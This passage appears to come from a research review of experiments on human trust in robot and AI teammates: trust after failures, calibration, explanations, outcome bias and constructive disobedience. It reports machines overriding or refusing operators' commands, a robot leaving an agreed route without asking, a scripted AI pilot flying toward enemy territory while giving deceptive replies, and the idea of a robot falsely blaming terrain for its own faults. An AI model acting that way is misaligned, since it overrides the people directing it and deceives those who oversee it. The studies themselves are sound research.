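Most of these experiments involve an adviser whose recommendations a person can reject. Simulations of remotely piloted aircraft are closer to the robot scout, because the machine has its own role and its teammates depend on it. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied 30 teams that had to photograph targets. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer, and an experimenter following a script played the pilot, which was presented as an AI.

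After a routine first mission, each team flew four missions with technical failures. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission and again after the last. Trust between the two humans tended to rise, while trust in the AI fell.

This may not show a separate standard, because the AI was one of the things that failed. It responded wrongly to messages, and in one of the failures the aircraft headed for an enemy waypoint while the AI gave deceptive replies. The human teammates did nothing comparable, and they began to send each other more useful information without being asked, which the AI's script never allowed it to do. A human pilot who behaved like the AI might have lost just as much trust, but Bhatti and colleagues had no teams with a human pilot to compare. One of the ratings between humans also went the other way, with navigators trusting photographers more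 after the routine mission than after the difficult ones.

McNeese and colleagues had found a similar decline in an earlier experiment with 22 teams and the same kind of scripted pilot. Each team took part in two long sessions, a week or two apart. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and a broader measure of trust in the team fell even more, from 3.24 to 2.35. Some of the lost trust was surely a response to a simulated cyberattack just before the second questionnaire, in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it.

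The individual questions are more informative than the averages:

| Statement | Synthetic pilot | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on them | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would give them a critical task that I could not monitor | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would let them have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| If someone questioned their motives, I would give them the benefit of the doubt | 3.21 | 3.76 |

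The last question matters most for an unapproved deviation. When a scout leaves the route without a word, the soldier has to guess why, and these participants were less willing to give the machine the benefit of the doubt. The experiment can't show whether their caution was a prejudice against machines or a fair response to a pilot that spoke in stock phrases and kept misunderstanding them.

Trust in a machine can return after a failure, as it did among teams directing robotic combat vehicles in a Minecraft simulation. Two operators in each of 22 teams rated their trust in their vehicle and their human teammates after each of six phases. When one vehicle broke down in the third phase, trust in the vehicles fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, while trust in the people hardly changed. By the fifth phase, trust in the vehicles had returned to its earlier level. The scenario included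 a repair, so even someone who held the perfect automation schema could reasonably have trusted the vehicle again.

All of these teams consisted mainly of students or other civilians, and in all of them the machine failed while the people did not. Most of the failures were of competence, unlike those in the Air Force trust game by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues or in Kox and colleagues' comparison of errors with deliberate choices.

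### Measuring calibration

Knowing that people trust a machine less than a human doesn't settle whether they trust it too little. For that, researchers need to compare trust with what the machine deserves. The most direct way is to count how often people follow its recommendations when they are right and when they are wrong:

reliance when right = correct recommendations followed ÷ all correct recommendations

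reliance when wrong = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

Ideally, the first figure would be 100% and the second 0%. High scores on both are a sign of overtrust, because the person is accepting bad advice along with the good, and low scores on both are a sign of undertrust, because the person is rejecting good advice. The gap between the figures shows how well a person can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

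Suppose, with invented numbers, that two operators, Ana and Ben, each get 100 recommendations from a robot. Each time, the robot chooses between two tracks, one clear and one mined, and it picks the clear one 80 times. Both operators rate their trust in the robot at 4 out of 5 and follow its recommendation 80 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
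| Followed when wrong | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Gap | 75 points | 0 points |
| Clear tracks chosen | 92 | 68 |

Ana chooses a clear track 92 times, 76 by following good advice and 16 by rejecting bad advice. Ben chooses one 68 times, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. The robot alone would have chosen 80 clear tracks, so Ana improves on its result and Ben makes it worse. Ben could expect the same total if he rejected a fifth of the recommendations at random.

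Comparing the operators' average reliance with the robot's reliability would miss this difference, because both follow the robot 80% of the time and it is right 80% of the time. Following a machine at the wrong times may be one reason adding a person to it often disappoints. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from a meta-analysis in which human-AI pairs did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

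Real people fall somewhere between Ana and Ben. In another study that Dreslin and Baweja review, 175 people used an AI's help to compare images. They generally accepted its correct recommendations and rejected its wrong ones, but they accepted wrong ones that looked convincing, especially when an image was very detailed.

Experience can limit the harm from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an AI commented on people's readings of medical images. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted it less. Undertrust is common too. In the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, participants estimated their adviser's reliability at 77% on average, although it had been right at least 90% of the time.

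These counts need an answer key, so they suit the scout's explosive detector better than its risk decisions.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

In the loan experiment by Rieger and colleagues, participants said they trusted the human expert more than the AI, but they followed the expert's recommendations no more closely than the AI's. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found a similar mismatch among professional screeners. They followed an automated aid more than novices did, but their trust ratings were unrelated to how much they followed it. Among novices, trust ratings were related only to how often they acted on the aid's alarms.

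One reason is that people also consider their own abilities. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* summarises the traditional view that people tend to depend on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Two soldiers might have the same opinion of the scout's route-finding, but the better map reader will overrule it more often.

Trust also seems to affect behaviour more when the partner is a machine. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared human and automated partners in a simulated industrial plant. The more people trusted either kind of partner, the more work they handed over, but the relationship was weaker for human partners. Perhaps people also give work to a human colleague out of politeness or fairness, which wouldn't apply to a machine.

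The same question about trust can mean different things for human and machine teammates. McNeese and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from research on trust between people at work. One question was whether participants would admit their mistakes to a teammate. Admitting a mistake to a colleague takes trust because the colleague may think less of you or tell others. A scripted pilot poses almost none of that risk, so a high score may only show that people aren't worried about being judged.

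Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that a robot should track indirect signs of its teammates' trust during a mission and adjust its behaviour accordingly. If a soldier stayed close to the scout robot only because there was nowhere else to go, the robot could mistake this for trust and wrongly take more freedom.

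### When one machine fails, do people distrust the others?

A soldier who loses trust in one robot may also lose trust in the next. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government services such as disability benefits. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had failed, and then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised the failure more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, which the researchers call *algorithmic transference*.

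Their explanation is that people see algorithms as an out-group, a group they don't belong to themselves, and tend to think that members of an out-group are all alike. They asked 300 people to rate how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. On a seven-point scale, humans averaged 5.3 and algorithms 1.9.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people hold one member's misconduct against a whole group, and found that the difference between AIs and humans depended on which groups people judged. Participants read about an AI or human assistant who deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, an AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as a human's damaged that of human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the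 assistant was named Ezal and participants judged AIs or humans in general. They thought worse of AIs in general after an AI's misconduct, but not of humans in general after a human's.

That is not very surprising, because a single story about a bad human assistant can hardly change anyone's view of humans in general. People have met thousands of other humans and are human themselves. The first experiment is the better guide to a military unit, where the question would be whether one bad scout makes people distrust other scouts.

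Participants in both sets of studies read about machines they would never use. Experienced operators may do better. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an Air Force experiment on the *pull-down effect*, in which one unreliable machine lowers trust in the reliable ones around it. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator each monitored four drones over six scenarios, in four of which one drone made errors. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, warned against relying on a single small study.

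In the Minecraft teams, trust depended less on whether a machine had failed. After the breakdown in the third phase, the operators whose vehicle still worked lost the most trust in their own vehicle in 18 of the 22 teams. The working vehicle had to leave its task to help the broken one, which may have made it seem less dependable.

Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one machine's failure to another depends on what the machines have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that different suppliers build the algorithms that government agencies use, so a failure in one is weak evidence about another. But two robot scouts may run the same software. If one takes a reckless short cut, the other would probably do the same in the same conditions, so a soldier who distrusts both judges them more accurately than one who distrusts only the first.

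## Do people accept a machine that leaves the plan or disobeys for a good reason?

Experiments have tested machine teammates that change a plan on their own initiative, as the robot scout does, and ones that refuse an order someone has just given them. People generally accept these departures from their wishes if the machine gives a good reason at the time. But most of the experiments were small, and in several of them the machine also turned out to be right, so it is hard to know how much the reason itself mattered.

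### A robot that takes the riverbed

The 2024 experiment by Kox and colleagues is the closest match to the scout's detour. Each of the 82 participants had to reach a drop zone with a four-legged robot before a helicopter arrived with supplies for the troops behind them. On the way, they counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs. The robot had to find the fastest yet safest route and cover the participant on all sides. Participants saw the planned route on a map and in a video, and the researchers told them to follow it strictly because the helicopter pilot was working to the same plan.

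On a training mission, the participant and the robot crossed a river by a bridge. On the next mission the river had dried up, and the robot turned off towards the riverbed before the participant could see it. The robot stayed silent with half of the participants. With the rest, it gave short spoken updates, and at the turn it said that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. It did not ask permission or wait for an answer, and participants had to stay close to it.

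Depending on the group, the team then either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or found the crossing blocked by quicksand and missed the helicopter. There were four groups of 20 or 21 people, one for each combination of explanation or silence with success or failure. Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale before the turn, after it, shortly before the outcome and after the outcome.

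Ratings fell immediately if the robot was silent at the turn, but not if it gave an explanation. Just after the turn, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher than those who had not. That gap shrank to 0.8 points by the end of the mission. The mission's outcome had a larger effect, as participants whose mission had succeeded gave final ratings 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed.

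Failure lowered the ratings by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, and the increase after success was also about the same for both robots. Kox and colleagues had expected failure to lower the silent robot's ratings more, because participants had already lost some trust in it. The final ratings of a silent robot that succeeded did not differ significantly from those of a talking robot that failed. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction between explanation and outcome.

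The turn and the outcome mainly changed how people judged the robot's ability and, to a lesser degree, its integrity. The turn hardly changed ratings of its benevolence. These were already higher in the successful groups before the turn, when nobody could know how the mission would end, so chance differences between the groups probably explain part of the final gap.

The spoken updates did not seem to distract participants, who counted barrels about equally well and reported similar workloads with and without them. The voice had no effect on ratings during the training mission, when nothing unexpected happened, even though it might have made the robot seem more humanlike. No group heard the robot announce the right turn without also hearing the explanation about the river, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reason mattered or only the warning.

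Whether the detour was justified is also debatable. The team was in a hurry, and the robot's job was to choose a fast, safe route. But the bridge was presumably still there, and the robot could have asked first. Under the Army's rules for human subordinates, it probably should have. Participants who heard the reason for the detour don't seem to have blamed the robot for not asking. Kox and colleagues still endorse a proposal that robots should ask before doing something unplanned, or that people should decide in advance when a robot may act alone.

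### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision made under uncertainty by its outcome. Kox and colleagues take the idea from the psychologists Baron and Hershey, who showed in 1988 that people think better of the reasoning behind a decision when the result is good. This is a problem for justified deviations because whether a deviation is justified doesn't depend on its outcome.

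Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's information gives it a 90% chance of arriving in time by the riverbed and a 70% chance by the bridge. The riverbed is the better choice, but it will still fail one time in ten. An operator who judges by results will blame the robot for those failures even though it chose correctly, and will approve of a reckless robot whenever it gets lucky.

But some of the 1.6 points may be perfectly reasonable. An operator who doesn't know how good the robot's judgement is can learn something from the result. Suppose a soldier thinks it equally likely that the robot is careful, and picks crossings that hold 90% of the time, or careless, and picks crossings that hold 50% of the time. After one failed crossing, the soldier should think:

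chance that it is careless = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%

After one successful crossing, the same calculation gives 36%. So even an unbiased soldier would trust the robot less after the quicksand, and would learn more from one failure than from one success.

The 2024 experiment cannot separate bias about the outcome from learning about the robot. In the failed missions, an on-screen message told participants that the riverbed had not fully dried, so the robot had been wrong, not just unlucky, when it announced that the river was dry. Participants also rated the robot rather than its decision. In a cleaner test, participants would learn the odds before the crossing, the mission would fail for a reason nobody could have foreseen, and participants would then judge whether the robot had chosen well.

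The effect of a bad result on trust probably depends on how severe it is. Kox and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier experiment in which people made an omelette with a humanoid robot and preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one. A dropped egg only delayed the meal, while the quicksand in the military game ended the mission. Yet the game's participants were mostly students who had nothing real to lose. If a good explanation could not make up for missing a helicopter in a game, it would probably help even less with a soldier whose teammate had been hurt.

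When a robot takes risks, some of its sound decisions will end badly, and its operators will trust it less each time, partly for good reasons and partly because of outcome bias.

### What a useful explanation contains

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, compared different explanations a robot could give for leaving its plan. In an online study, 148 people watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed a planned path and, in a later search, departed from one. The robot and its human partner debriefed after each search, and the researchers varied the robot's explanation for the departure in four ways.

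Trust in the robot and ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity fell after it left the plan. The explanations that best limited the damage gave a reason for the departure and showed that the robot was aware of its surroundings. The dry riverbed is such a reason, because it shows the operator that the robot noticed something real and responded to it, which makes a malfunction a less likely explanation.

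Participants in *Explanations and trust* also held the robot more responsible, and the human less, after the robot left the path. If this happens outside the laboratory, people will see a robot that acts on its own initiative as the one to blame, even where the law and the chain of command hold its operator responsible.

The explanation at the riverbed prevented a loss of trust, while even the best explanations in the videos only made the loss smaller. Timing may be one reason, since the robot at the riverbed spoke as it turned and the robot in the videos explained itself after the search was over. Kox and colleagues mention a study of automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust when they came before an event rather than after it. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including whether people took part or only watched.

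### Who has authority over the route

When people disagree with a robot, having control may affect their trust more than the robot's explanations do. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied disagreements between a person and a robot about how to perform a task. Participants trusted the robot more when they had more control during the conflict, but its explanations had no significant effect on trust.

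Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech varied control more systematically, using an automated pilot, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*. They put 27 people, nearly all without flying experience, in a mock aircraft cabin and asked them to find enemy ships hiding among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego. The aircraft had to fly close to each ship to classify it, but took damage if it came within range of an enemy's weapons. The automated pilot flew a search pattern, and the participant could click on a map to send the aircraft somewhere else.

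Each participant flew with four versions of the autonomous pilot, at two levels of workload. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes how the versions divided authority and responsibility.

| Version | What the pilot does with the person's request | Who must avoid enemy weapons |
|---|---|---|
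| Waypoint | Always flies to the chosen point | The person |
| Collaborative | Accepts or refuses, without giving a reason | The person |
| Collision avoidance | Flies to the chosen point but steers around enemy weapons | Both |
| Search optimisation | Flies to the chosen point, and suggests search patterns if asked | The person |

The collaborative version frustrated participants most, and in interviews they mainly complained that they couldn't see the logic behind its decisions. This fits the case of the silent robot at the riverbed. But participants were also responsible for avoiding damage, while the pilot could refuse the turns they might have used to avoid it. People might resent that arrangement even if the pilot fully explained its decisions. The researchers did not test a pilot that explained its refusals, so they could not tell the two causes apart.

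Frustration is also different from distrust, and Agbeyibor and colleagues did not report trust separately for each version. Participants on average rated their own performance highest with the version that frustrated them most. Under the lighter workload, they also answered questions about the situation correctly most often with that version.

Participants' clear favourite was collision avoidance. They liked keeping full authority over navigation while the pilot helped to protect them. Yet this pilot also departed from the simplest reading of their instructions, because it didn't always fly straight to the point they had chosen. The way it did so may explain why nobody minded. For each enemy ship, it calculated a safety margin:

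margin = (distance to the ship)² − (radius of its weapons zone)²

At 5 km from a ship whose weapons reach 3 km, the margin h is 5² − 3² = 16. At the edge of the zone, it is zero. The pilot started from the steering command û that would take the aircraft directly to the chosen point, and carried out the closest command u that kept every margin from shrinking too fast. It minimised (u − û)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every ship, where α(h) is a limit that falls to zero at the edge of the zone. Far from any enemy, the limit made no difference and the aircraft flew exactly as the person asked. Near an enemy, the aircraft deviated only as much as safety required, and the screen showed the planned detour as a line of green dots.

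This pilot therefore met several of the conditions people set for human deviations. It served the shared purpose, kept the change proportionate and disclosed it in advance. The change also reduced danger, whereas the scout's short cut increases danger.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews for Intelligence, Surveillance*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compared collision avoidance with the waypoint version. With collision avoidance, the aircraft took less damage but missions lasted longer. In a few crowded scenarios, the calculation had no solution, and the autonomous pilot flew into enemy range without warning. When participants failed to take over, the aircraft was damaged, and they said afterwards they trusted the pilot less.

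Under the heavier workload, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation around them when flying with the waypoint version, but only 44.4% did with collision avoidance. With the waypoint version, the researchers asked how many red targets had appeared; with collision avoidance, they asked which part of the search area had the fewest ships. Participants may have stopped paying attention with collision avoidance because they trusted the pilot to keep them safe, or the second question may have been harder.

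### Refusing an unsafe order

All of these machines had some freedom to choose a route. A machine that refuses a direct order has more to justify, because the person has already said what they want. *Constructive disobedience* means refusing or changing an instruction to serve the instructor's own goal or to prevent harm. Some writers argue that machines should be able to do this, but that does not settle whether people trust a machine that does.

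In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) distinguish two situations in which a machine might disobey. In one, the order conflicts with an ethical principle. In the other, the person is missing a fact and would not have given the order if they had known it. Briggs and Wasylyshyn think the second is probably more common and that most earlier research concerned the first.

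The test used a written scenario about two warehouse robots. A remote worker first asked both robots to move a pallet to an empty area, and both did. The worker then told each robot to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot agreed and blocked the exit. The other apologised and declined, because it "would be violating safety regulations by blocking an emergency exit".

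The 60 volunteers came from two US Navy research and engineering centres, and 55 of them passed at least three of the four attention checks. Each read about both robots and rated both on several published scales.

| Measure | Scale | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
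| "Trustworthy" (one question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, as was a similar difference on another scale designed for robots. The difference in willingness to rely on the robot was almost one standard deviation. The refusal improved participants' opinion of the robot's competence even more than their opinion of its ethics, which makes sense, since recognising an emergency exit requires some knowledge of the warehouse.

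Still, the robot that refused scored only a little above the middle of the scale for reliance. Participants wanted a good way to monitor its decisions as much as they did for the robot that blocked the exit. They also rated it 0.76 points lower for predictability on an 11-step scale. Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this a predictability penalty and found a similar one in an earlier study. The spread of answers suggests a margin of error of about one point either way, so the penalty is not clear from this experiment alone.

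The scenario was about as favourable to disobedience as possible. The robot was right about a real danger, refusing had no downside, and participants knew where the exit was. They also judged the two robots side by side, as outsiders. A worker who had given the order and was now behind schedule might react differently.

The robot that refused also told people more, while the obedient one only said "Okay". The largest differences on the scale for robots were on whether the robot provided appropriate information and feedback, not on anything to do with safety. Testing a robot that warned about the exit and then obeyed, or one that refused without giving a reason, would have shown how much of the extra trust came from the refusal. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) have since proposed, in *Beyond Justification*, that a refusal may earn more trust if the robot adds something constructive to its reason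 for refusing.

Real robots will sometimes refuse safe orders or fail to notice a hazard. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that such mistakes could make people trust a disobedient robot less than one that always obeys, and they have begun to test this. If a robot is often wrong, its operator has to check every refusal and may decide that an obedient machine is less trouble.

People also need to agree with the reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a study of care robots by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which participants preferred a robot that refused to give a patient medicine without consent. They also cite Malle and Phillips, who found that people trusted a robot more if its decision in a moral dilemma matched their own view. Hardly anyone favours blocking an emergency exit, but soldiers could disagree about the scout's short cut, so even a perfect explanation would persuade only some of them.

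### Overriding commands to finish the job

In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Schermerhorn and Scheutz had ten students lead a robot on an imaginary planet and give the orders themselves. Each student had to find boxes that stood for rocks and "measure" them by solving two-digit multiplications on paper. Meanwhile, the robot had to find a spot with a clear signal and transmit the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes, and the mission failed if the data did not get through in time.

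Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed commands and three with one that could act independently. The independent robot gave each of its goals a priority:

priority = importance × urgency

Importance was the expected benefit minus the costs, and urgency could grow as the deadline approached. The priority of obeying the student stayed constant at (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. The priority of transmitting the data was (1,800 − 200) × 0.46 × t ÷ 240, where t is the time in seconds. It rose by about 3 points every second and overtook the priority of obeying after about 196 seconds. Even before then, from 150 seconds, the robot would start looking for a good signal by itself. If the student then told it to do something else, it declined and gave its reason, for example that it couldn't stop because it was looking for a place to transmit.

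On average, students got their data through in 2.6 of three runs with the independent robot, compared with 0.8 with the obedient one. They also gave the independent robot fewer commands, 54 compared with 80. They completed the same number of multiplications with both robots and got slightly more of them right with the independent one, although that difference could be due to chance.

Afterwards, the students said how far they agreed with statements about each robot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

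| Statement | Independent robot | Obedient robot |
|---|---|---|
| It was helpful | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| It was cooperative | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| It acted like a member of the team | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| It appeared to disobey my commands | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| It was annoying | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The independent robot had refused commands from nine of the ten students, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people overlook disobedience when it helps the team. That may be right, but a robot that never refused a command scored 4.7 for disobedience, so the students can't have taken the statement to mean only deliberate refusals. They may also have counted commands that the robot misunderstood or carried out badly.

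The statistical evidence is also weak. With ten people whose answers varied by more than three points, the study could have detected only a very large difference in perceived disobedience. The published significance levels match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. On the more usual two-sided test, the result for team membership would just miss the conventional threshold for significance, and the results for cooperation and annoyance would miss it by more.

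Outcome bias may also have affected the students' judgments, because the mission usually succeeded with the robot that overrode commands and failed with the one that obeyed. Students might have liked the independent robot for its success, regardless of whether they thought it had a right to refuse them. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a follow-up with "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's initiative would harm the team. They also suspected that people might mind disobedience more from a robot in the same room than from a shape on a screen.

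### Refusing to help

A refusal feels different to someone who needs the robot at that moment. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come for 30 seconds because, out of the player's sight, it was helping someone leave the building. Half of the players read only that the robot was busy, while the others also read that it had to help someone evacuate first.

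The game regularly asked players how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explained the evacuation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by more than three points even though the robot was saving a life, which is about as good a reason as it could have. The explanation helped only later. By the end, players who had received it trusted the robot almost as much as before, while the others had regained only about half of the trust they had lost. Webb and colleagues suggest that the first reaction was emotional and that people took longer to think about the reason.

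Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. The average score fell by 6.35 points out of 100 among players who were told nothing more and by 5.79 among those who got the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and Webb and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanation worked. But the drops are almost the same size, so the questionnaire gives little support for the difference players reported during the game.

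The result seems to conflict with the riverbed experiment, where an explanation prevented any loss of trust. This may be because the riverbed robot was still helping the participant when it left the plan, while the firefighting robot left the player facing a fire. It may also be because players gave their ratings at the moment the robot refused. The scout has features of both robots, since it stays with the soldier, but the soldier may feel that it has put the mission ahead of their safety.

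Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot attributed the deviation to external circumstances and worst when it attributed it to a lack of integrity. This result and the one about awareness of surroundings in *Explanations and trust* suggest that people respond well to reasons outside the robot. Designers might therefore be tempted to build a robot that could blame the terrain for a detour caused by its own faulty software, so operators would need some way to check the explanation.

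### How the cases differ

| Case | Explanation | Reason | Who bore the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverbed (Kox and colleagues) | Given to half | Efficiency | The participant and the troops awaiting supplies |
| Refused route requests (Agbeyibor and colleagues) | None | Unknown to participants | The crew |
| Steering around weapons (Agbeyibor and colleagues) | Detour shown on screen | Safety | The crew, through longer missions |
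| Emergency exit (Briggs and Wasylyshyn) | Given | Safety | Nobody |
| Transmission deadline (Schermerhorn and Scheutz) | Given | Mission success | Nobody in real danger |
| Evacuation (Webb and colleagues) | Given to half | Another person's safety | The player who needed help |

The evidence most consistently supports having the machine explain itself. People reacted worst when it gave no reason, and an explanation helped in the two experiments that compared one directly with silence or a curt reply. The main exception is the finding by Welzel and colleagues that explanations made no significant difference.

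People accepted both safety and efficiency as reasons, but it is much harder to say whether they prefer safety, because no experiment changed only the reason and kept everything else the same. In the warehouse and the aircraft, the machine's safety reasons came with a reduction in danger to people, and the refusals in the firefighting game protected a stranger at the player's expense. The one-sided stop-work rules for human workers suggest that the difference between the two reasons should matter.

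The scout's decision differs from all of these cases because the scout knowingly exposes a soldier to more explosives to save time. The robot at the riverbed told participants only that its route was faster, not that it was more dangerous. People who accept a shortcut when the machine explains it may still object if the explanation is that the machine chose to put them in more danger to save time.

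The studies also leave out many of the people who would work with such machines. The Navy staff in the warehouse study were professionals, but they only read about the robots. Most other participants were students or members of the public playing a game. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for robots' refusals and is unrelated to the other paper of that title, describes research on trust and refusal as small-scale and hard to reproduce.

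None of the six cases in the table included a human teammate who did the same thing as the machine, and neither did the videos in *Explanations and trust*. The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues compared a robot with a human soldier, but it concerned an explosion that followed an error or a deliberate choice. In the studies of human employees, supervisors gave slightly lower ratings to people who broke rules for good reasons, while the Navy staff gave higher ratings to a robot that refused an order. But the robot was enforcing a rule, so the contrast doesn't show that people are more lenient with machines.

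A human scout who left an agreed route without saying anything would also worry the soldier behind. The 1.2-point gap between the silent robot and the talking one may therefore reflect a dislike of silence from any teammate, and have little to do with the robot being a machine.

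## Is a deliberate risk judged more harshly than an error?

The scout may lead the soldier to within a few metres of an explosion because its sensor missed the device, or because it decided that a quicker route was worth the danger. The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues is the most direct test of whether the reason changes people's opinion of the scout when the outcome is the same, and whether they judge a robot differently from a human.

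### One explosion, two explanations

Each of the 44 students played a military scout on two missions of about 12 minutes, one in a forest and one in a deserted village. They had to search for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A guide with a sensor for explosives walked ahead and gave three directions through a headset, but the students could not reply. The guide was a four-legged robot for 22 students and a human soldier for the other 22. An experimenter in the next room controlled the guide in both groups. Students with the human guide met this person beforehand, while the others believed the robot was acting by itself.

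After the first direction, the guide reported that they had avoided an explosive. The explosion came after the second direction. The guide then explained what had happened and later gave a third direction. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and again before they learned whether the third direction was good.

On one mission, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and admitted, "I failed to advise you correctly". On the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. In both messages, the guide acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

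| Rating | Before the explosion | Just after it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The explosion lowered ratings of ability by about 1.8 points, and ratings of integrity and benevolence by a little less than one. Up to then, ratings were similar in the two missions. After the guide blamed its sensor, benevolence ratings recovered fully and integrity ratings almost fully. After it said it had chosen the quicker route, integrity ratings hardly changed, and students rated its benevolence, or concern for them, even lower than they had just after the explosion.

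By the end, students rated the guide 1.1 points lower on benevolence for a deliberate risk than for an error. Based on the published figures, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 44 students.

Kox and colleagues had expected the guide's perceived ability to recover more after the choice, which implied a competent decision, than after the weak sensor reading. It recovered partly in both cases. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor and excused the guide. One wrote that the human guide had "trusted his device". Students with the robot made the same distinction, although a robot's sensor is part of the robot.

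They may have been too lenient about the sensor. A weak sensor will miss similar explosives on any route, while a guide that favours speed is mainly dangerous when time is short. A soldier could also tell that guide to put safety first next time, but couldn't improve a sensor by instructing it. Someone who cared only about surviving the next patrol might reasonably prefer the guide that deliberately took the risk.

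Research on how people judge each other suggests why the choice did more lasting damage. According to *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), people give more weight to good evidence than to bad when judging competence, but more weight to bad evidence when judging integrity. For example, one brilliant game shows that a person can play chess, but one theft counts for more than many honest days because thieves also behave honestly on most days. The firefighting study, *When Robots Say No*, makes the related argument that a robot that declines to help may seem more responsible for the result than one that makes a mistake.

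The guide that chose the quick route put the mission ahead of the student's safety but gained nothing for itself. In most earlier experiments on robots with bad intentions, the robots kept money or broke promises. Kox and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since robots have no greed, and wanted a choice that a well-meaning teammate could make. The guide's choice still lowered its benevolence rating, which is reasonable if benevolence means looking after the person's own interests. The students had learned something true about the guide's priorities, so their lower ratings may have been better calibrated than their earlier ones.

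### What else differed between the explanations

Besides giving different reasons, the guide with the weak sensor admitted that it had failed, while the other defended its decision. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that the admission may have turned the error message into an apology, and in earlier work they had found that an explanation with an expression of regret repaired trust. Some of the 1.1 points may therefore be due to the admission. A better comparison would add a guide that admits it took the wrong risk and one that reports a weak sensor without accepting any fault.

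The guide also waited until after the explosion to reveal that it had put speed ahead of the student's safety. The students may have resented learning this so late, which Kox and colleagues suspect is part of the reason integrity did not recover. They expect a guide that states its priorities before the mission to lose less trust. The scout could easily tell the soldier before setting out that it will accept some extra danger to arrive by dark, which would give the soldier a chance to object.

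Every choice in the experiment ended in an explosion, so outcome bias may have added to the loss of trust. A student who heard that the same gamble had ended in a safe arrival might not have minded it.

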